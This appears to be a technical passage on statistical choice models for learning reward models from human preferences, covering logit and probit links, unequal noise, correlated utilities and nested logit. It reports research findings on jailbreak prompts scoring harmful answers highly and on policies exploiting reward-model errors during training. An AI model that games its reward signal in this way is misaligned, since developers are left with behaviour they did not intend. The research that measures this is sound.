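At a reward gap of 5, the logit model predicts four times as many upsets as probit. Developers seldom have enough comparisons of one pair to measure a win rate above 99%, so they have to use the model to infer it from more evenly matched pairs. Suppose A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time. Logit predicts that C will beat A in 0.28% of comparisons, and probit predicts 0.05%.

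This matters for policy training because the formula for $\pi^*$ exponentiates the reward. A win rate of 73% implies almost the same reward gap under both models, 0.99 under logit and 1.04 under probit in the same units. A win rate of 99% implies gaps of 4.60 and 3.95. With $\beta = 0.1$, the 99% gap multiplies the better response's relative probability by $e^{46}$ under logit and $e^{39.5}$ under probit. If the reference model was $e^{43}$ times less likely to write the better response, which is possible for long texts, the policy trained on the logit reward would favour that response by about 19 to 1, while the policy trained on the probit reward would favour the other response by about 30 to 1.

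Probit is also more sensitive to labelling mistakes. If an annotator mistakenly chooses a response whose reward is 8 units lower, the mistake adds 8.0 to the logit loss and 13.6 to the probit loss. The size of the gradient with respect to the reward gap never exceeds 1 under logit. Under probit it is 2.9 in this example and keeps growing as the gap widens. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that research on rating game players favoured the logistic curve because it fit the data better and was mathematically convenient. Without evidence about very lopsided comparisons, a developer has little reason to switch to probit.

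### Unequal noise

Letting the amount of noise vary is a bigger change. If response $i$ has reward $V_i$ and its noise has standard deviation $s_i$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{V_A - V_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right).$$

The denominator is the standard deviation of the utility difference. It would be smaller if the two utilities were positively correlated, which the multinomial probit allows. Statisticians call noise with unequal variance heteroscedastic. A response might have a large $s_i$ because annotators disagree about it, as with a joke that some find funny and others offensive.

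Unequal noise can fit win rates that Bradley–Terry can't. In the earlier example, A beat B 55% of the time, B beat C 80% of the time and A beat C 60% of the time. Rewards of 0.26 for A, 0.13 for B and 0 for C reproduce all three rates if the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for A and 0.11 for B and C. Under this model, A is slightly better than B on average but more divisive, which is why it beats C less often than B does. A gets the highest reward, whereas Bradley–Terry gave the highest reward to B.

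A win rate gives only the ratio of the reward gap to the standard deviation of the noise, so it can't determine either one separately. A gap of 0.25 with a standard deviation of 1 gives a win rate of 60%, and so does a gap of 1 with a standard deviation of 4. The smaller gap would suggest that the two responses are similar in quality, while the larger one would suggest a real difference in quality that annotators dispute.

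Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that comparisons alone cannot determine the common scale of the rewards and standard deviations. If annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own arbitrary scale, as Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. Even within one prompt, three responses give only three win rates, while the model has four free quantities: two reward gaps and two ratios of standard deviations. Estimating the standard deviations separately for each prompt would require at least four responses per prompt, with repeated comparisons of every pair. Preference datasets typically have two responses per prompt, so a neural model has to learn which responses are noisy from patterns across prompts.

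### Scale and taste

Marketing researchers met the same problem when they compared groups of consumers. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models*, warned that the scale of utility in a logit model is inversely related to the error variance, so groups that differ only in how consistently they choose get different coefficients.

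Suppose a developer fits a reward made of an accuracy score and a brevity score. The estimated weights are 2 for accuracy and 1 for brevity among specialist annotators, and 1 and 0.5 among crowd workers. Both groups trade accuracy against brevity at the same rate, so the crowd workers could have the same tastes as the specialists with twice the noise.

If the crowd workers' weights were 1 and 1, they would trade off accuracy and brevity differently from the specialists, and noise alone could not explain the difference. But their choices still wouldn't show how their tastes differ. They could have the same noise as the specialists and care half as much about accuracy and just as much about brevity, or they could have twice the noise and care just as much about accuracy as the specialists do and twice as much about brevity.

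An analyst can test whether noise alone could explain the difference between two groups by fitting two models. The first gives both groups the same weights and estimates a single number for how noisy one group is relative to the other. The second gives each group its own weights. If the second model fits much better, the groups have different tastes. Comparing raw coefficients, or raw reward gaps from two reward models, does not test this.

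Scale can also vary from person to person. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (2010) includes a version in which everyone has the same relative tastes but some people choose more randomly than others. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies this version to reward learning, multiplying one shared reward by a scale that depends on information about the annotator. A scale of 1 for everyone gives Bradley–Terry, and a negative scale describes someone who tends to choose the worse response.

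A model that gives all annotators the same reward and lets only the scale vary between them treats every departure from that reward as a difference in reliability. If most annotators like long answers and a minority prefers short ones, the model may assign the minority a low or negative scale even though their choices are consistent. Before discounting a group's labels, a developer should check whether its annotators give the same answers when they judge the same pairs again.

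### Reward models that learn a distribution or a scale

Researchers have nevertheless trained reward models with learned noise. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) is an early example. It studies hidden context, meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they followed. One version of the model outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each response and uses the formula with $\Phi$ above. Another outputs probabilities for evenly spaced utility values.

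They tested both on HH-RLHF, where some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. To measure hidden context, they calculated the share of the total variance in utility due to differences between the responses' means. For the mean-and-variance version, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. A lower share on the combined data is expected because it mixes two criteria. The exact values are harder to interpret because the calculation pools responses to different prompts, whose rewards are not comparable.

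Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a model. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of jailbreak prompts. The version with a list of utility values did so for 32% when responses were ranked by mean utility, but for only 13% when they were ranked by the 1st percentile of each distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. A cautious ranking can help even if the overall scale is arbitrary, because multiplying a prompt's means and standard deviations by the same positive number doesn't change the order of its responses.

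However, a learned variance does not measure how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot that could mention a grant for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant has a utility of 10 for the 20% of users who qualify and −1 for the others, who find it annoying. Its average utility is 1.2, but responses that leave it out win 80% of comparisons. A model with normal noise would give mentioning the grant the lower reward whatever the variance, because a normal distribution has the same mean and median. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone.

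*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also learns a distribution for each response, in this case over ratings from 1 to 9. It uses the probabilities a language model assigns to the nine digits, so it needs no new output layer. The probability that A beats B is the probability that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. Unlike a normal distribution, this one can have two peaks, for example if half the annotators would rate a response 2 and the other half would rate it 8. Ties count for neither response, so the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats A can add up to less than one. If all nine ratings were equally likely for both responses, each would beat the other with probability 44%.

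Training a 32-billion-parameter model with the Bradley–Terry loss instead reduced its benchmark scores by 1.1% to 2.1%. Labeling each response as good, normal or bad had a larger effect on calibration, which is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match how often it is right. These labels reduced the average calibration error from 10.6% to 5.2%.

Fang and colleagues use similar labels to solve the identification problem. For each response they add two yes-or-no labels, which state whether its utility exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. If the response passes them with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, and $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

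$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad V = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

With thresholds at 0 and 1, a response that passes the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time has a reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it passed the first only 69% of the time, its reward would still be 1, but its standard deviation would be 2.

They trained reward models based on Llama 3.2 3B on four datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair. For two of these datasets, the table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model scores the better response higher.

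| Training data | Bradley–Terry | Learned variance | Learned variance with thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 71.7% | 73.2% | 78.4–82.1% |
| HelpSteer3 | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.9–83.8% |

Learning a variance from comparisons alone made little difference to accuracy. In reinforcement learning, the policy trained with it soon began to exploit the reward model's errors, while the thresholds kept training stable. But the threshold labels came from another reward model or from DeepSeek models acting as judges. The other methods had no access to these labels, so some of the improvement may come from the extra information about quality in them. The labels are also based on one fixed score per response, so they contain no direct information about how much human annotators disagree.

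Khorasani and colleagues instead give each prompt its own noise scale, $q(x)$, and use annotators' statements of how strongly they preferred a response. They work with direct preference optimization (DPO), where the reward is implicit in the policy's probabilities. A stronger preference sets a larger margin $m$ that the reward gap should exceed, and the loss is the negative logarithm of

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)-m}{q(x)}\right).$$

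Known margins sometimes reveal the scale. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each with a margin of 1. Adding the fractions for the first two comparisons and subtracting the third cancels all the rewards and leaves $-1/q(x)$, so the three fractions determine $q(x)$. If the margin for A over C were 2, the margins would cancel too, and the scale would remain unknown. Khorasani and colleagues prove that, in general, the margins identify the scale unless they are themselves differences between fixed numbers attached to the responses.

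A single pair of responses can never meet this condition, and most prompts in their data have only one pair. They therefore trained five auxiliary policies, each with a fifth of the prompts held out, and used them to calculate reward gaps on the held-out prompts. They then trained a small network to predict the scale, limited to between 1/2 and 2, from features of the prompt.

The best version also divides each response's log-probability ratio by the response's length. With this version, an 8-billion-parameter model beat ordinary DPO on 65.3% of 800 test prompts from HelpSteer3, compared with 56.6% for the same method with a constant scale. The learned scale won 57.7% of direct comparisons with the constant one. MixDPO, which draws the scale at random and is therefore a kind of mixed logit, won 48.1% against DPO. A reward model judged all these comparisons, and each method had a single training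 run. The learned scale seems useful, but Khorasani and colleagues caution that it may reflect the auxiliary policies' errors as well as uncertainty among annotators.

### Unknown link functions

Econometricians have also developed ways to estimate utilities without choosing a noise distribution. These methods fall into two groups, which differ in what they assume and what they recover.

Charles Manski's maximum score estimator, from 1975, chooses the rewards that put the preferred option first in as many comparisons as possible, regardless of the size of the reward gaps. It assumes only that the better option wins more than half the time, so some comparisons can be much noisier than others. But it identifies only which option in each pair is better. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, that can be enough to find the weights up to a common factor. With a flexible neural reward model,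 though, the gaps could change in countless ways without changing which response has the higher reward.

A single-index model assumes more. It says that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Psi(V_A - V_B),$$

where $\Psi$ is an unknown increasing function that is the same for every comparison. This rules out unequal noise, but it lets the analyst learn about the gaps as well as the order. At first sight, one could replace every gap with its cube and adjust $\Psi$ to match. But gaps must add up. If A is 1 above B and B is 1 above C, then A is 2 above C. Cubing gives 1, 1 and 8, which do not add up. With enough variety in the responses and comparisons, the only change that leaves all the sums intact is to multiply every gap by the same number.

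Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, carries this idea over to language models. The remaining uncertainty about scale is harmless if the developer fixes the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy and then chooses $\beta$ to match, because the choice of $\beta$ cancels any rescaling of the rewards. Kallus proposes three ways to train the policy:

- Fit the best increasing curve $\Psi$ for the current policy, update the policy, and repeat.
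- Estimate the win rate at each gap by averaging over comparisons with similar gaps, in a way that makes small errors in the curve matter less.
- Compare the gaps in different comparisons with one another, which avoids estimating the curve.

The last method has a simple practical version. Let $g_i$ be the reward gap in favour of the preferred response in comparison $i$. Ordinary DPO minimises the sum of $\log(1+e^{-g_i})$ over comparisons, while this version minimises the sum of $\log(1+e^{-(g_i+g_j)})$ over pairs of comparisons. Its loss still contains a logistic curve, so the guarantees Kallus proves for an unknown link don't fully apply.

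In simulations with 1,000 comparisons, Kallus moved the true link steadily away from the logistic curve. At the furthest point, the option with the higher reward won only 56% of the time when the reward gap was 1, but 94% when it was 2. DPO did well when the link was logistic and worse as the link moved away. The averaging method earned the highest reward throughout. The method based on pairs of comparisons was only partly robust.

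An experiment with a small Qwen3 model and 5,000 prompts gave similar results, except that the pairs-of-comparisons method was the most stable of the three. The experiment used preferences generated by a reward model and an artificial link function, so it doesn't show that human annotators depart from the logistic curve in this way. An unknown link function also can't explain the violations of strong stochastic transitivity that Chawla and colleagues found.

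Assuming less about the noise can require much more data. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, the error of the maximum score estimator shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as much data. Methods that compare gaps across comparisons need only four times as much to halve their error.

### When the order of rewards is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that developers do not need the gaps between rewards, because the purpose of a reward model is to identify good responses. Any increasing transformation of the true reward should therefore work. They call a reward that preserves the correct order "order consistent" and show that Bradley–Terry is one of several ways to get one.

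The order of the rewards is enough if the developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Policy training with a KL penalty also depends on the gaps between rewards. For example, if the reference policy produces three responses equally often and $\beta=1$, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 lead to probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Rewards of 2, 0.1 and 0 have the same order but lead to 77.8%, 11.6% and 10.5%. With many prompts and a limit on the total KL divergence, the gaps also determine how far the policy should move from the reference policy on each prompt.

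The choice of link function hardly matters if the learned reward is only used to rank responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their average utility under almost any noise distribution, provided the noise is independent and identically distributed across responses. The result assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can assign any value to each response.

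Sun and colleagues instead propose an ordinary classifier, which developers can implement with standard classification software. It takes a single response as input and predicts whether that response won its comparison. The log-odds of this prediction serve as the reward. With unlimited data, the classifier learns each response's average win rate against the responses it was compared with, so in the earlier example it would rank B above the divisive A, as Bradley–Terry does.

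## Letting utilities be correlated: the multinomial probit

The models in the previous section drew the noise on each response independently. An annotator who unexpectedly liked one joke was no more likely than anyone else to like a similar joke. The multinomial probit drops this assumption and treats the utilities of the $n$ responses to a prompt as jointly normal:

$$U \sim N(\mu, \Sigma).$$

The vector $\mu$ contains the average utilities, which serve as the rewards. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has each response's variance $\sigma_{ii}$ on the diagonal and each pair's covariance $\sigma_{ij}$ off the diagonal. If the utilities of two responses are positively correlated, a person who likes one more than most people do tends to like the other more too. This is probably true of two jokes about the same politician. The utilities of a blunt answer and a heavily hedged one might be negatively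 correlated.

### Counting the parameters

The model has $n$ averages and $n(n+1)/2$ distinct variances and covariances, but, as with logit, choices can't reveal the level or scale of the utilities. Fixing the level by subtracting one response's utility from all the others leaves $n-1$ average differences and $n(n-1)/2$ variances and covariances of those differences. Fixing the scale removes one more parameter. The number left is

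$$(n-1) + \frac{n(n-1)}{2} - 1.$$

This is 4 parameters for three responses, 53 for ten and 5,048 for a hundred. The logit model has 2, 9 and 99.

*Exercise 4* (Train and Croissant, 2026) fits a multinomial probit to the choices of 453 commuters between bus, driving alone, carpool and rail. The software subtracts the utility of the bus from the other three utilities, which gives a 3 × 3 covariance matrix with six distinct entries. It then sets the first entry to 1 and estimates the other five.

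The correlation between two responses' utilities depends partly on how the model is normalised. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) gives an example with two covariance matrices for three responses. In the first, the utilities are independent with variance 1. In the second, the variances are 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25, and the last two utilities have a correlation of 0.27. Choice data cannot distinguish the two matrices, because the difference between any two utilities has variance 2 in both. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues normalise utilities to sum to zero, which gives three independent, equally variable responses a correlation of −0.5 with one another. With hundreds of responses, the correlation this introduces is negligible.

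### What pairs reveal

For a pair of responses, the earlier formula for unequal noise gains a covariance term:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{s_{ij}}\right), \qquad s_{ij}^2 = \sigma_{ii}+\sigma_{jj}-2\sigma_{ij}.$$

As before, a win rate determines only the ratio of the average gap to $s_{ij}$, the standard deviation of the difference. If one response is a copy of another with a typo corrected, almost everyone will prefer the corrected copy, but only slightly. A correlated probit can describe this as a small gap with an even smaller $s_{ij}$. Bradley–Terry assigns a reward gap of 2.9 to any 95% win rate, whether the improvement is trivial or important.

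Suppose responses A, B and C all have an average utility of zero and a variance of 1. Every pair then splits 50–50, whatever the correlations are. Now let A and B have a correlation of 0.9, let C be independent of both, and ask annotators to choose from all three. C wins if $U_C-U_A$ and $U_C-U_B$ are both positive. Each difference has a variance of 2, and their covariance is $1+0.9=1.9$, so their correlation is 0.95. Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation $r$ are both positive with probability $1/4+\arcsin(r)/2\pi$, so

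$$P(C \text{ wins}) = \frac14 + \frac{\arcsin(0.95)}{2\pi} \approx 45\%.$$

With independent utilities, $r$ would be 0.5 and C would win a third of the time.

| Correlation of A and B | Win rate in every pair | Share choosing C from all three | Share choosing A, and share choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 38.5% | 30.8% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 44.9% | 27.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |

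At a correlation of 1, B is a duplicate of A, like "feline" and "cat".

Pairwise comparisons can also mislead when average utilities differ. Suppose C is a plain answer, A adds a few jokes and B adds many. The table compares two models of these responses. In the independent model, the rewards are 0.5 for A, 0.25 for B and 0 for C, and each response's utility has a variance of 1/2. In the correlated model, the rewards are 0.5, 0.35 and 0. Measured relative to C, the utilities of A and B have standard deviations of 1 and 1.4 and a correlation of 0.93.

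| | Independent model | Correlated model |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| A beats C | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| B beats C | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| A wins from all three | 48.7% | 34.6% |
| B wins from all three | 31.7% | 36.7% |
| C wins from all three | 19.7% | 28.7% |

The models agree on every pair but disagree about which of the three responses would be most popular. In the correlated model, people who enjoy jokes often like B even more than A, and people who dislike them prefer C. A beats both B and C head to head, but fewer people have it as their favourite. The reward for B also differs between the models, so pairwise comparisons don't determine the relative sizes of the reward gaps either.

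Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any multinomial probit with at least three responses, infinitely many others predict the same pairwise win rates, even after the analyst has fixed the level and scale. Counting parameters suggests why, since there are $n(n-1)/2$ win rates and $n-2$ more parameters than that. The main step of the proof is to change the averages slightly and then adjust the variances and covariances to keep every ratio $(\mu_i-\mu_j)/s_{ij}$ the same. If the change is small enough, the adjusted covariance matrix is still valid. Responses with equal averages need a separate argument, which is simpler because each beats the other half the time whatever the variance of their difference.

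The theorem concerns win rates, which don't record who made each comparison. Several comparisons by the same annotator contain more information. In the example with all averages at zero, an annotator who prefers C to A will also prefer C to B 90% of the time if A and B are correlated at 0.9, but only 67% of the time if they are independent. This assumes the annotator's tastes stay the same between comparisons. Cattelan reviews models for studies in which each person judges every pair, such as one where 303 Viennese students compared six universities.

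### What choices among three add

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also prove that comparisons among three responses identify the averages and the whole covariance matrix, up to level and scale. Their proof uses the probabilities of the six possible rankings of three responses. A developer could ask annotators for full rankings, or combine best-of-three data with pairwise data:

$$P(i \succ j \succ k) = P(j \text{ beats } k) - P(j \text{ is best of } i,j,k).$$

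This works because anyone who prefers $j$ to $k$ either ranks $j$ first or ranks only $i$ above it. Best-of-three data on a single set are not enough without the pairs, because they provide only two free shares and the model has four parameters.

The proof then turns the problem into geometry:

1. With three responses, the two utility differences form a normal cloud of points in a plane. Three lines through the origin, one for each possible tie, cut the plane into six wedges, and each wedge corresponds to one ranking.
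2. Stretching the plane makes the cloud round without moving any point to a different wedge. The share of points on one side of a line is a pairwise win rate, and it determines how far the line is from the cloud's centre.
3. Once those distances are known, the probability of a suitable wedge depends only on its angle and rises as the wedge widens. The ranking probabilities therefore determine the angles between the lines.
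4. The angles show how much the plane had to be stretched in each direction, which gives the covariance matrix.

With more than three responses, each set of three has its own arbitrary scale. If two sets share a pair, the variance of that pair's utility difference must be the same in both, so the analyst can use it to put the two sets on the same scale and repeat this until all the sets are linked.

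This argument assumes unlimited data. For finite data, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues give an algorithm that chooses which sets of three to ask about and estimates every average and covariance to within $\varepsilon$. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, it needs at most

$$n^2\,\varepsilon^{-2}\,\gamma^{-24}$$

rankings, where every ranking of every three responses has probability at least $\gamma$. They also prove that any method needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ observations involving each pair, so the dependence on $n$ and $\varepsilon$ is close to the best possible. With 1,000 responses and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ is already 100 million.

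The bound grows as $\gamma^{-24}$, so halving the probability of the rarest ranking multiplies it by $2^{24}$, or about 17 million. Some rankings are rare when one response is clearly worse than the others or when two responses are nearly the same. In the earlier example, 5% of people rank A first, C second and B third when the correlation is 0.9, compared with 17% under independence. But this is an upper bound, and the matching lower bound doesn't include the $\gamma^{-24}$ factor, so the amount of data actually needed may be far smaller. If the analyst knew everything in that example except the correlation, 400 best-of-three choices would estimate it with a standard error of about 0.1 if its true value were 0.9, and about 0.26 if it were zero.

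### Sushi, jokes and films

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested the model by using one person's ranking of four items to predict which of two other items that person preferred. A logit model can't use the ranking because its noise terms are independent, but a correlated model can use someone's taste for one item to predict that they will like a similar one.

They first used synthetic data with known averages and covariances. The table shows median accuracy over repeated runs.

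| Average utilities | Covariance matrix | Logit | Probit from pairs | Probit from three-way comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Entries of plus or minus one | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Equal | Random | 50% | 51% | 67% |
| Random | Independent, equal variances | 70% | 66% | 70% |
| Random | Entries of plus or minus one | 79% | 95% | 95% |
| Random | Random | 63% | 68% | 71% |

With equal average utilities, the probit trained on pairs did no better than guessing, as the theorem predicts. When the utilities were independent, it estimated correlations that did not exist and did worse than logit. With unequal averages, pairs contain some information about the covariances, which was sometimes enough for accurate predictions.

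The real data came from a survey of sushi preferences, a collection of joke ratings, and film ratings from MovieLens and Netflix. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues converted the ratings into rankings. In some versions, the model received only a label for each film. In others, it received an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent the film's description.

| Data | Logit | Probit from pairs | Probit from three-way comparisons |
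|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, everyone ranked the full menu | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| MovieLens, films with 1,000 or more ratings | 62% | 60% | 61% |
| Netflix, films with 100,000 or more ratings | 62% | 59% | 62% |
| MovieLens, 50,000 or more ratings, embeddings | 59% | 55% | 59% |
| Netflix, 150,000 or more ratings, embeddings | 61% | 56% | 61% |

The probit trained on pairs was less accurate than logit in all 16 combinations of data and item features. A developer who has only unlinked pairs should therefore not estimate an unrestricted covariance matrix. Three-way comparisons improved the probit's accuracy by one to five percentage points, mostly just enough to match logit. It beat logit's median accuracy only on the full sushi menu, by two points. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues explain that average popularity has a strong effect in these datasets, which leaves less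 for the correlations to add.

The estimated correlations were plausible, at 0.56 between *Spider-Man* and *Spider-Man 2* and −0.41 between *Memento* and *Pearl Harbor*. They also changed which items the model recommended together. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used each model to design the sushi menu with the highest expected utility, assuming that each diner picks their favourite item on it. For a menu of one item, every model chose fatty tuna. For a menu of two, logit chose fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, while the probit trained on three-way comparisons paired sea urchin with one kind of tuna. Sea urchin divides opinion, and people who dislike tuna tend to like it. The probit's menus of two and three items included the favourite of more people in the test data.

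This suggests that modeling correlations would be most useful to developers who show users several drafts or predict a particular user's choices. A developer choosing one response for everyone would compare average utilities, so correlations would matter mainly through their effect on the estimates of those averages. The experiments didn't use comparisons of language-model responses, so they don't show how large the benefit would be for language models.

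Collecting three-way comparisons doesn't help if the developer then splits them into pairs and trains an ordinary reward model. In the example where A and B have a correlation of 0.9, suppose that each best-of-three record becomes two pairs, with the winner beating each loser. C would then appear to beat A 62% of the time, even though each wins half of their direct comparisons. In a related method that draws the losing response independently of the winner, the Bradley–Terry loss provably recovers a reward that orders responses in the same way as the true one (*Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data*, 2026), but that reward contains no information about correlations.

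### Warnings from econometrics

Bunch (1991), in *Estimability in the Multinomial Probit Model*, explains that giving a multinomial probit the right number of free parameters does not guarantee that choices can determine them. In one specification, two options have correlated utilities with the same variance, and a third option's utility is independent with its own variance. Fixing the scale leaves two parameters, the correlation and the third option's variance, but choices determine only one combination of them.

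The earlier example has this structure. With all averages at zero, C wins 45% of the time in each of these cases:

- A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and C has a variance of 1.
- A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and C has a variance of 3.
- A and B are independent, and C has a variance of 19.

The three cases also predict the same probability for every ranking, so the data can't show whether A and B are alike or C is divisive. This specification appeared in a 1979 book on probit, and later researchers repeated it and used it in a simulation study. Bunch and a colleague found specification errors in a significant proportion of the published applications they reviewed. One study treated a covariance parameter as estimable even though there were only two options. A developer with two responses per prompt could make the same mistake.

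Bunch recommends first estimating the covariance matrix of the utility differences, then asking which correlations between the original utilities could have produced it. Imposing a structure too early may force the software towards an impossible answer. In Bunch's example, assuming independent utilities would imply a variance of −0.4 for one option, even though the covariance matrix of differences is valid. Monfardini and Santos Silva (2006), in *What can we learn about correlations from multinomial probit estimates?*, show that the estimates sometimes contain information about the original correlations. Labels that judge each response on its own, like the thresholds that Fang and colleagues use, could also help if they came from human annotators, because they would show directly whether people disagree about C.

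*A Note on Identification in the Multinomial Probit Model* (Keane, 1992) shows that even in a correctly specified model, identification is "extremely tenuous" without exclusion restrictions, although they aren't formally required. An exclusion restriction is an assumption that some variable affects the utility of one option but not the others. For example, the bus fare affects only the utility of taking the bus. If the fare rises and former bus passengers mostly switch to the train, the analyst learns that bus and train are close substitutes. A commuter's age could affect the utility of every option, so differences in choices by age don't show as clearly which options are close substitutes.

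Keane's warning is consistent with the proof for three-way comparisons because they involve different data. Economists often have one choice per person from a single set of options. With four options, that gives only three independent choice shares for estimating eight parameters, so the analyst relies on variables such as cost to identify the rest. Rankings also reveal each person's second choice, and a developer can vary which responses appear together.

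Reward models have a natural exclusion restriction, because they normally compute each response's reward from only the prompt and that response. A developer could use this by adding a factual error to one response and recording which of the unchanged responses annotators choose instead. The test is informative only if the error lowers the response's average utility without changing how its utility correlates with the others. It also fails if annotators judge a response partly by the other responses shown with it.

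### Responses that never repeat

Many people can rank the same fixed list of items on a sushi menu, but a language model can write an unlimited number of responses, and most appear in a preference dataset only once. That is too little data to estimate a separate covariance for each pair of responses. Even with a fixed list, the economist Rémi Piatek explains, adding options creates so many covariance parameters that the model becomes prohibitively difficult to estimate.

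One solution is to calculate the covariance from the responses' features. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives each type of person a reward $\phi(x,y)^\top\theta_i$, where $\phi$ is an embedding of the prompt and response and $\theta_i$ contains that type's weights. If the weights vary across people with covariance matrix $\Omega$, then two responses to the same prompt have covariance

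$$\phi(x,y)^\top\,\Omega\,\phi(x,y').$$

In the joke example, a single feature measuring the amount of joking could be 0 for C, 1 for A and 1.4 for B. If people's weights on that feature had a standard deviation of 1, this would nearly reproduce the correlated model, except that A and B would have a correlation of 1 instead of 0.93. A new response needs no new parameters, because its embedding determines its covariance with every other response. But an embedding with 1,000 numbers would still give $\Omega$ about 500,000 distinct entries. Factor models assume that tastes differ along only a few dimensions, so a model with five factors would have about 5,000 parameters.

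This structure also weakens the impossibility result for pairs, which applies to an unrestricted covariance matrix over a fixed list. If the same $\Omega$ applies to every prompt and the average weights aren't zero, win rates for sufficiently varied embedding differences determine $\Omega$ and the average weights up to scale. The accuracy of these estimates depends on how close people's rewards are to being linear in the embedding. In the film experiments with embeddings, the probit trained on pairs was still one to five percentage points less accurate than logit.

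Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, fitted a factor model to nearly 1.4 million comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. Their correlations are between 129 chatbots, not between individual responses. They write the covariance matrix as

$$\Sigma = D + \Lambda\Lambda^\top,$$

where $D$ gives each chatbot its own variance and $\Lambda$ contains its scores on up to three shared factors. Including the covariance changed the rankings more than any other modelling choice, mainly among the lower-ranked chatbots. The treatment of ties did more to improve the fit. Ameli and colleagues treat the variance of each utility difference as identifiable. Without the factor structure, pairwise data would determine only its ratio to the gap between the averages, so their estimates of chatbot similarity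 depend on that structure being roughly right.

Another option is a kernel, a fixed formula that turns the similarity of two responses into a covariance. *Multinomial probit with structured covariance for route choice behavior* (1997) does something similar for routes through a road network, which has too many possible routes to give each pair its own covariance. It builds the covariance matrix from the overlap between routes. Two routes that share most of their roads have similar utilities, because a driver who dislikes a shared road dislikes it on both.

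Overlap is harder to define for text. Two answers to a political question may have nearly identical wording but reach opposite conclusions, so people who like one dislike the other. A kernel based on general textual similarity would give their utilities a strong positive correlation. A learned $\Omega$ could make the correlation negative, but only if the embedding separates the two conclusions and the training data include enough people who disagree about them.

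## Grouping similar responses: nested logit and generalized extreme value models

Nested logit needs far fewer parameters than an unrestricted multinomial probit, and its choice probabilities have a closed-form formula. The analyst groups the responses into nests and estimates one extra parameter per nest, which determines how strongly the utilities of the responses in that nest are correlated. Nested logit belongs to the generalized extreme value (GEV) family, and one theorem gives the choice probabilities for every model in that family.

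### McFadden's theorem

McFadden, in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, builds each model from a generating function $G$. Write $y_i = e^{V_i}$ for the exponential of option $i$'s systematic utility. The function $G(y_1,\dots,y_n)$ must meet four conditions:

- It is never negative.
- Multiplying every $y_i$ by the same positive number multiplies $G$ by that number.
- $G$ grows without limit as any single $y_i$ does.
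- Its first derivatives are never negative, its second derivatives with respect to two different options are never positive, its third derivatives with respect to three different options are never negative, and so on with alternating signs.

Any such function gives a random utility model with the choice probabilities

$$P(i) = \frac{y_i\,G_i(y)}{G(y)}, \qquad G_i = \frac{\partial G}{\partial y_i}.$$

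The proof closely follows the derivation of the logit model. The noise terms have the joint distribution

$$\Pr(\varepsilon_1\le x_1,\dots,\varepsilon_n\le x_n)=\exp\!\big(-G(e^{-x_1},\dots,e^{-x_n})\big).$$

The alternating signs keep the probability density from going negative. Each noise term is still Gumbel on its own, but the terms can now be correlated. By the second condition, all the utilities fall below $u$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-u}G(y))$. The density for option $i$ being chosen with utility $u$ is $y_iG_i(y)\,e^{-u}\exp(-e^{-u}G(y))$, and integrating over $u$ gives the formula. The mean of the highest utility is $\ln G(y)+0.577$, which measures the value of the whole set.

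The simplest choice is $G=\sum_j y_j$. Every derivative $G_i$ is then 1, and the formula reduces to the softmax.

### Nested logit and the dissimilarity parameter

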